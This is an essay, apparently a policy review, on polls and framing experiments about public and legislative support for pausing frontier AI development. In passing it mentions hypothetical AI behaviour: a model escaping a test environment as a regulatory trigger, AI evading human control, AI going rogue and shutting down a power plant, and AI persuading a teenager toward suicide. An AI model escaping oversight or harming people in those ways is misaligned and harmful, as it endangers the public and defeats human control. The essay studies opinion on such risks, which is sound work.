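A reader of the same essay on LessWrong objected that the shepherd's neighbours are the ones who have to respond to the alarm. If they value the flock less than the shepherd does, they will stop coming while the shepherd still thinks it worth shouting. Finance ministers are in the neighbours' position, since they would suffer the political damage from a pause that campaigners request. The comparison is imperfect because an AI catastrophe would harm the ministers too. *Should we cry "wolf"?* raises the opposite possibility, that neighbours who have come once will find it easier to come again.

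The best evidence on how people behave comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the American south-east and found that the local false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Deaths are better evidence than survey answers, so false alarms probably do some harm, but people evidently keep responding to a system that is usually wrong. Taking shelter takes only a few minutes, however, and a government asked to halt an industry would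 probably lose patience sooner.

AI has one modest test case of its own. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing misuse, then released it that November without disaster. Critics still mention it, and by 2024, according to Willison, anyone could train a similar model for about $20. Yet four years after the GPT-2 warning, warnings about much stronger models brought ministers from 28 countries to a summit in Britain. The mistaken warning did not stop officials from listening to later ones, although few officials had heard of GPT-2.

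Triggers agreed in advance, like those Anthropic has argued for, would let legislators act before anyone pays for a pause. A law could, for instance, allow a regulator to halt training only if a model escaped from a test environment. Such a law would cost companies little when it passed, and it would already be in force if an accident happened. But the triggers would have to detect the danger before it was too late, and by the time the regulator had to apply them, the companies would be larger and better able to persuade it that the triggers had not quite been met.

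## What the public and officials say when asked about a pause

Governments have been refusing to pause AI, although most people say they want something close to a pause. In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought it was developing too fast, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so the result doesn't depend on who volunteers for online surveys.

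According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Their view is closer to the slowdown Amodei asked for than to the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

### Three years of much the same answer

Public unease about the pace of AI predates the incidents of 2026. In February, five months before the July attack, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The comparison with September is rough because 16% chose Pew's "not sure" option. In May, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) cites a YouGov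 poll from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down.

Pew's longest series on AI follows a similar pattern. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has hardly changed since. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% again in June 2026.

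Gallup (2026), in its survey with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. But a majority has favored going slower since 2023, so governments cannot have been waiting for one to form.

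### From "slow" to "ban"

The earliest polls on a pause came a few weeks after the 2023 letter. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording, and 19% to 23% against. The research group Rethink Priorities then changed the question to reduce people's tendency to give the answer they think is expected. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed.

Later polls have found more support, but pollsters also asked a different question. In mid-2025 the survey company Verasight asked about a "temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% in favour and 16% against. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed the pause, but not that others opposed it. The question also concerned AI that most people would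 have thought of as a future technology, so they could support a pause without expecting to lose anything they used. The wording may therefore explain more of the 16-point rise since Rethink Priorities' poll than any change in opinion does.

Polls also need careful reading when their sponsors have a stake in the issue. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter, published a poll in which just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked about Sanders and Casar's proposal, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported 68% support overall and 63% among Republicans. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so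 it is unclear how many respondents wanted only one of them.

One survey shows the effect of wording more clearly than comparisons between pollsters can, because the same people answered several versions within two days. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours stronger rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 through opt-in online panels. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the questions in full. Eighty-two per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". AIPI also described a law under which building systems more powerful than today's "would be made illegal for the time being", until research proved them safe. Sixty-three per cent chose this law over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards.

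| Proposal | For | Against or preferring the alternative | Date and sample (US) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute |
| Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% | September 2026, more than 1,300 likely voters | Common Dreams |
| Temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | 67% | 16% | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | Verasight |
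| Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds | – | September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | Future of Life Institute |
| Ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute |
| The same ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute |

Opponents of a pause can fairly cite the 21%, but it does not mean that the other 79% opposed a halt. At least 42% of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards, so for them it was probably an acceptable second best. The wording also slightly favored the standards, which were described as stopping AI from evading human control or helping to make biological weapons, while the description of the ban named no danger. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls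 this option "an outright ban", although it would end when research proves safety, and campaigners would call that a conditional moratorium.

The gap between 82% and 21% supports Clare's advice to campaign for proof of safety instead of a pause, even if the two would have the same effect in practice. Many voters seem to support a halt described as a safety requirement but prefer something milder to one described as a ban. In a real campaign, though, voters would hear opponents point out the similarity, which AIPI's respondents did not.

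### Naming a price, or China

When pollsters mention a cost, it is usually slower AI development. Demand Progress, a campaign group, cites a poll in which 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". It also cites a Gallup finding that 80% wanted the government to put safety first even if that slowed development. The last two results are 23 points apart even though both questions mentioned the same cost, which may be because "safety" is more popular than "government oversight".

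The public already thinks AI is moving too fast, so slower AI is an odd drawback to ask them about. The earlier break-even calculation assumed that a one-year pause would cost 1% of GDP, or about $2,400 per American household. None of the questions described here expressed the cost this way or asked people to imagine that their pension fund had fallen by a fifth, so the answers give little idea of how much support would remain once people felt the effects.

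Mentioning China reduces public support for caution less than officials' statements suggest. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful AI development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid development. AIPI found a similar result in June. After a preamble about staying ahead of foreign competitors, 69% preferred a focus on safety review and 19% preferred helping American companies move quickly.

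But voters also want to keep the country's lead in AI. In the same AIPI survey, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% put developers' freedom to innovate first. AIPI asked voters to weigh competition with China against companies' freedom, whereas Fox asked them to weigh it against caution. A president who refuses to pause alone can therefore accurately cite the AIPI result, and a senator who wants a pause can accurately cite the Fox result.

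Stopping only if rivals stop too would let the United States be cautious without giving up its lead, but Americans are much less united on international coordination than on the need for caution. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May. They ranked protecting the public above promoting innovation by 80% to 19%, but split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. AIPI found more support for shared standards, 55% to 26%, when it compared them to agreements on aviation and nuclear technology and let people say they were unsure.

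An agreement with inspections is pause campaigners' best answer to the objection about China, but it is less popular with the president's own voters than almost anything else they propose. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. That provision is probably more likely to divide voters by party than the pause itself.

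### Jobs and loss of control

Polls offer support both to advocates who want to lead with jobs and to those who want to lead with catastrophe. In the September AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about half gave promoting innovation the same importance, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. With support this high for both human control and worker protection, the answers don't show which one people would give up for the other.

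People give more definite answers about jobs when they are asked for a prediction. Pew found in June that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more jobs. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 7 in 10 expected AI to cut jobs. A smaller share, 41% of workers, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center early in 2026 that they were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI. These predictions may matter politically, since a poll described in CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found that people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely than others to want the government to restrict its use.

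Worry about losing control of AI is also common. Most Americans told CBS News in September that they worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. AIPI reports that 84% agreed there was a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. That statement combined two claims, and people tend to agree with statements that sound responsible, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, these answers count against the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be unable to engage with the idea. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, and seemed to have no trouble considering both concerns.

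These polls don't show which subject would win more support for a pause, because the pollsters did not randomly vary the message. Experiments that do can test this more directly.

### A large majority that seldom thinks about AI

Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The July questionnaire offers no list of answers, so people name whatever comes to mind (Gallup, 2026). The category closest to AI is the advancement of computers and technology. It received 1% of answers in April 2026, less than 0.5% from May to July, and 1% again in August and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Far more people named the government or the cost of living.

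By this measure, concern about AI had not risen by September 2026, even after the July attack. The September survey began before the heads of the leading companies asked for a slower pace, so it is weak evidence of how their appeal affected opinion. In a sample of about a thousand people, 1% is ten people, so the small changes are not meaningful. The measure somewhat understates concern about AI, because someone who has lost a job to a chatbot may answer "unemployment", and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may answer "the cost of living". A voter may also care a good deal about AI and still rank four other issues higher. Even so, the results give officials no evidence that extinction risk will decide an election.

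In AIPI's survey, 74% of voters thought AI would become a more important political issue and 15% thought it would become less important. They were predicting what other people will care about, though, which is easy to do. The public has favoured slowing AI for three years but has not made it a priority. AI's low ranking matches the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey in five countries and supports Trippenbach and colleagues' argument about salience.

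### Britain, the European Union and China

British polls look much like American ones. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 adults for ControlAI, 87% said they would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans. The drop between the two questions is similar to the one AIPI found, but smaller. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, neither of which campaigns for a pause, surveyed 3,513 people and found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. These respondents support something like the "power to stop" that the House of Commons committee found missing, but the question concerned products already in use, not the training of new models.

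Evidence from the European Union is less direct. In a Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people in spring 2024, 62% viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% thought they needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Because the questions were about workplaces, the answers are weak evidence of attitudes to frontier training, but they do suggest that people can want strict rules and still view the technology fairly positively.

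Surveys that cover China mostly ask about AI's benefits, and there is little sound evidence on whether Chinese people would want a pause. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a national priority to a stranger. The enthusiasm is probably real, but it has little bearing on the prospects of a joint pause, since Chinese voters would not decide on one.

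### What officials say, and to whom

Legislators rarely answer surveys, so there is much less evidence about them. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler, Kevin Wei and Baobao Zhang surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. A majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many of the officials felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. Local policymakers have no power over frontier training, although some go on to Congress.

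Politicians may also be wrong about what their voters think. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American politicians about opinion in their districts on nine issues, and found that in 2014 state-level politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found that senior congressional staff also misjudged their constituents' opinions, and that those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. Neither study covered AI. If the same error applies, some legislators who hear mostly from AI companies may not know how many of their voters want AI to slow down. Lobbying could then affect policy without changing anyone's opinion of the risk.

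The most detailed account of legislators' reactions to extinction risk comes from ControlAI. Leticia García Martínez and her colleagues briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three signed ControlAI's statement, which had more than 100 signatories by December 2025.

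These numbers may not represent all legislators, because members chose whether to accept a meeting. The five chambers had about 1,750 members between them, so the first 70 were about 4% of the total. If those who accepted were typical, ControlAI could expect nearly 600 signatures after briefing everyone. If they accepted because they were already worried, it may have found most of its likely supporters early. The list grew to more than 100, which makes the most pessimistic estimate unlikely, but that is still only about 6% of members. To narrow the range, ControlAI could choose legislators at random, try hard to meet all of them, and count those who refused.

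Signing a statement also commits a politician to little. García Martínez's account is good evidence that many politicians will listen to a warning about extinction without laughing, but not that they would vote to close an industry. American politicians have been reluctant to answer more specific questions. In August 2026 reporters asked possible 2028 Democratic presidential candidates whether they backed Sanders's proposed pause, and they avoided the question, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Axios also reports that many Republicans, and some Democrats, were trying to show that they were against AI after having been close to the industry. Candidates evidently saw an advantage in sounding tough on AI and a danger in endorsing a pause.

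### What a majority is worth to a politician

In the Data for Progress poll, 68% of voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. A politician who endorses it gains votes overall only if opponents are less than about 2.7 times as likely as supporters to change their vote over the issue. For example, if 1% of supporters switch to the politician, the gain is 0.68 percentage points, and losing 2.7% of opponents would cancel it.

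There is no sign so far that ordinary opponents of a pause care much about the issue. In Verasight's poll, 36% of adults strongly favoured a temporary pause and 5% strongly opposed it. A politician who only speaks in favour of a pause probably risks little with the public and may gain something. Public Citizen cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because of its large risks, although regulation is much easier to support than a pause.

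Ordering a pause is riskier, because voters would then see what it cost. If a third of the 68% who support a pause turned against it after their savings fell, support would drop to 45% and opposition would rise to 48%. Polls can't show how many would change sides, because the people polled have never lived through a pause.

Refusing a pause is politically safer than it looks from the polls. AP-NORC found that only 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was handling AI, but only 1% name AI as the country's main problem, so the low rating does little damage by itself. Measures supported by large majorities have failed in Congress before. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks fell six votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate.

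Neither party has yet won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A party could gain from this lack of trust, but only among voters who care enough about AI to change their vote.

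## What experiments show about describing the danger

Researchers can test which message would win people over to a pause by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups. If the groups' answers clearly differ, the messages are probably the cause. Experiments on AI have measured how worried people are, which policies they support and what they later do. A message can change one of these without changing the others, which explains much of the apparent conflict between studies.

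None of the experiments described here compared how messages about jobs and messages about extinction affect support for a halt to frontier training, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

The closest evidence comes from Johanna's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* It describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if criminals misused it or if it escaped human control. One covered only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

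Participants then read a short summary of opinions on both sides and said whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development. The frightening article raised support the most. People were more likely to back the pause if they felt more afraid, and less likely if they felt more hopeful. The frightening article also raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

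Support for regulation followed a different pattern. All three articles made people more favourable to a federal agency that would approve AI systems as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The hopeful article raised support slightly more than the others, apparently because its readers found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. A campaigner who wants a new agency may therefore win more support by explaining how it would work than by frightening people further.

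These results are tentative. Each group had about 300 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, an experiment with groups that size has less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points. Johanna admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The experiment also used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the frightening article may have produced the effect.

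A 2021 American experiment seems to contradict the dissertation, but it was about support for AI itself, which someone campaigning for a pause would be pleased to see fall. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people who read about AI as a form of progress became more supportive of related policies, and people who read about its risks became less supportive.

Climate research suggests that frightening messages can make some people more sceptical of the danger. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students at Berkeley an article on global warming that ended either with devastating consequences or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after the frightening ending. In a second experiment, on 45 people, Feinberg and Willer first prompted half of them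 to think of the world as just, then showed everyone videos of children in danger. Those who had been prompted became more sceptical and less willing to cut their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer argue that innocent children facing disaster contradicts the belief that people get what they deserve, so some viewers refuse to believe in the disaster.

Forty-five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) later tested 11 ways of communicating about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to provoke negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other. A frightening message can still backfire with a minority, and most of the benefits in the larger trial came from people who weren't already sceptical. The Oxford results show a milder version of the same problem. Readers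 found the frightening article less credible, which offset part of its effect.

### Whether extinction crowds out everyday harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risk, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

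In the February experiment, people who read about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause it 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point. In the June experiment, the difference was 0.25 points. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three or four would have appeared true by chance alone.

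One result supports the critics. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment found no such fall. On the whole, the experiments are good evidence against the distraction claim, at least over one sitting, and against the idea that worry about AI extinction must displace other worries. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee with time for one AI bill has to choose among dangers, while a survey respondent can rate them all highly.

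Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the potential impact of both about equally. This is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. A ten-point scale may not let people show how much worse they think extinction would be.

Five headlines are also a weak test of how much argument can change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people at Harvard before and after Soares spoke about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event lasted about an hour and included a conversation in which Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match 89 who answered both surveys. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent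 disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The mean answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from bands as much as 20 points wide, and the median could only move from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. Fifteen people who said they had heard only a little about the subject moved furthest, by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered their estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

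The newcomers' answers fit Alfour's view that persuasion is easy once someone hears the full case. But they had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, there was no control group, and some may have wanted to please the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The survey had no question about a pause.

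### Jobs and children against extinction

The evidence that extinction is the weakest message comes mainly from a test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times.

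Of the six themes, jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health. This complicates the case for emphasizing near-term harms, because a catastrophic danger did better than two everyday concerns. People may be put off less by the size of a danger than by the difficulty of imagining how it would happen.

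Forced choices show which message people prefer, but not how much each message changes their views. Suppose a message about extinction raised support for a pause by five points and a message about jobs raised it by two. Most people could still pick the jobs message as more compelling because it concerned their own lives. Extinction can therefore rank last here even though a frightening article about catastrophe raises support for a pause the most in the Oxford experiment.

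Even the most compelling description of the danger may not be enough to get people to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who worried about losing their jobs rarely connected that worry with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

The gap between everyday and unfamiliar harms is smaller when surveys ask about punishment. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws. Seventy per cent of voters would hold a company liable if its AI persuaded a depressed teenager to die by suicide, 69% if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and only 43% if its AI gave a student incorrect help. Voters evidently didn't dismiss the idea of a rogue AI, although a power plant shutdown is far less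 severe than extinction.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on elections. They told each participant about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI, choosing both party and position at random. Candidates of both parties gained support when they backed laws making AI companies liable for harm to children. Candidates who wanted to limit state regulation or speed up power supplies for data centres did worse. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their own vote, and none of the hypothetical candidates wanted a pause. Still, the result suggests that politicians can gain support by protecting children without taking a position on frontier training.

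### Warnings from company heads and a real incident

The research firm Engagious tested a message that combined everyday harms with catastrophic risks. In focus groups in late July and again in August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed laws.

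In July, the script argued that people should take catastrophic risk seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes that argument as fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For August, the firm replaced the argument with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible.

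People were not randomly assigned to the two scripts, and the scripts differed in more than the break-in. The August script also included an admission that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. Even so, the finding fits what people said. It also raises a doubt about ControlAI's briefings, which open with the names of scientists and company heads. That opening may work well in Westminster but less well with American conservatives.

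The July groups supported all six proposed laws whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The laws included government testing, incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, but not a halt to training. Campaigners for measures like these may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

### Sooner dates and bigger numbers

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about job losses from AI when the losses seem closer. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read one of three short texts, which said that experts expected AI to be able to replace most workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for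 retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry by itself. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found that date more believable. If so, a campaigner who names an early date gains urgency but loses credibility, and the two effects roughly cancel out. With about 600 people in each group, the experiment had only around a 40% chance of detecting a five-point difference on an evenly split question, so it could easily have missed a small effect. People might also respond differently now, after watching AI improve for two and a half more years.

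Adding detail to a warning can also weaken it. In seven experiments reported in *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told some participants that AI would replace 77% of jobs, including those in services, manufacturing and agriculture. They gave others the same forecast with a figure for each sector (24%, 26% and 27%, which add up to 77%). Participants who saw the separate figures thought mass unemployment less likely, felt less threatened by AI and were more supportive of AI research and development.

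Wu and colleagues think people treat each sector in a plain list as added evidence, but average the numbers when they are given them, and here the average is only about 26%. The detailed version reduced the sense of threat even when it predicted a larger total loss. The effect appeared mainly in people who are comfortable with ambiguity. The study covered only unemployment, but a campaigner who gives separate small probabilities for engineered viruses, cyberattacks and loss of control might also reduce the sense of threat.

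### From opinion to action

The best evidence on whether talk of job losses leads to action comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026). In October and November 2024, they ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. One group read an optimistic statement about AI and automation by an imaginary politician, another read a pessimistic one, a third read a balanced one, and a fourth read nothing. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

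Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. But when Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, all three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, and by similar amounts, so the pessimistic statement increased demand for government action without making people much clearer about which action they wanted.

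The statement describing the danger had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3 and 3.5 points. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in 14 of those who said they would. Signing meant waiting until the end of the survey and following a link to another site, a small effort compared with calling a senator. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences.

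Climate messages also change opinion more than effort. In the trial by Vlasceanu and colleagues, which tested 11 approaches, the largest gain in belief in climate change was 2.3%, from making it feel closer, and the largest gain in policy support was 2.6%, from writing a letter to someone in a future generation. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious number-checking task, but none of the approaches increased the amount of work they did, and several reduced it. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports that vivid, personal letters about climate change, written by AI, stirred people's emotions but did not make them more likely to act.

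| Message | Worry or belief | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening article on AI catastrophe | Rose | Rose, both for regulation and for a six-month pause | Small rise in people's stated intention to read or talk about the risk |
| Job-replacing AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Rose when the three groups were combined | No detectable change | Not tested |
| Pessimistic political statement on jobs | 12 points more people mentioned job losses | Up 6.7 points for intervention in general | No significant change in willingness to sign a petition |
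| Climate messages in 63 countries | Up 2.3% at best | Up 2.6% at best | Sharing up 12.1% at best; no increase in tree planting |

The petition result is a problem for Trippenbach and colleagues' plan to start with jobs. But messages about catastrophe have not been shown to produce action either, because the Oxford experiment recorded only what people said they intended to do. Unlike these experiments, a real campaign repeats its message for months, recruits people's friends and gives supporters something to join, so one text's failure to produce action is weak evidence that a campaign would fail. The effect of a single text on opinion fades quickly, which suggests that campaigners need that repetition.

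### What it would cost, and who else would join

These experiments on AI all varied the description of the danger but left out the cost of preventing it. In a climate experiment that did vary the cost, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary climate agreements. The agreements differed at random in their cost to households, how countries shared that cost, how many countries took part, and what happened to a country that broke its promise. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's choices while the others vary.

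Support fell as the cost rose. It increased when more countries took part, when they shared the burden in ways people thought fair, and when a country that missed its target faced a small penalty. The costs ranged from about 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP, which includes the 1% assumed earlier for a one-year pause. If people think about a pause as they do about cutting emissions, its terms could change support at least as much as whether the danger is described as job loss or extinction. That would favour a conditional pause with inspections over a halt by one country. The comparison is limited because a country that cuts emissions alone doesn't usually fear that its rival will gain a decisive military advantage.

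The largest conjoint experiment on AI suggests that it may be harder to win public support for international rules in the countries that matter most. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports the experiment, which in December 2025 asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This effect was about four times as large as that of putting governments rather than companies in charge, or of making rules international rather than national.

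People in five of the countries preferred international rules, Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The Chinese preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not about training frontier models, so people might feel differently about a treaty to prevent extinction. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others. Senior officials mostly belong to that group, which may be one reason they are more willing than the public to accept the risks.

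American conservatives may be more open to an agreement once they have thought about China. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. But in the Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. A national poll is stronger evidence than a few men in a focus group, but Fox asked about coordinating regulation in general, without raising the worry that China would be unconstrained.

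Support for a ban or pause also depends on the alternative offered, for data centres as well as frontier models. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards. An experiment will overstate support for a pause if it leaves out the milder law that opponents would offer.

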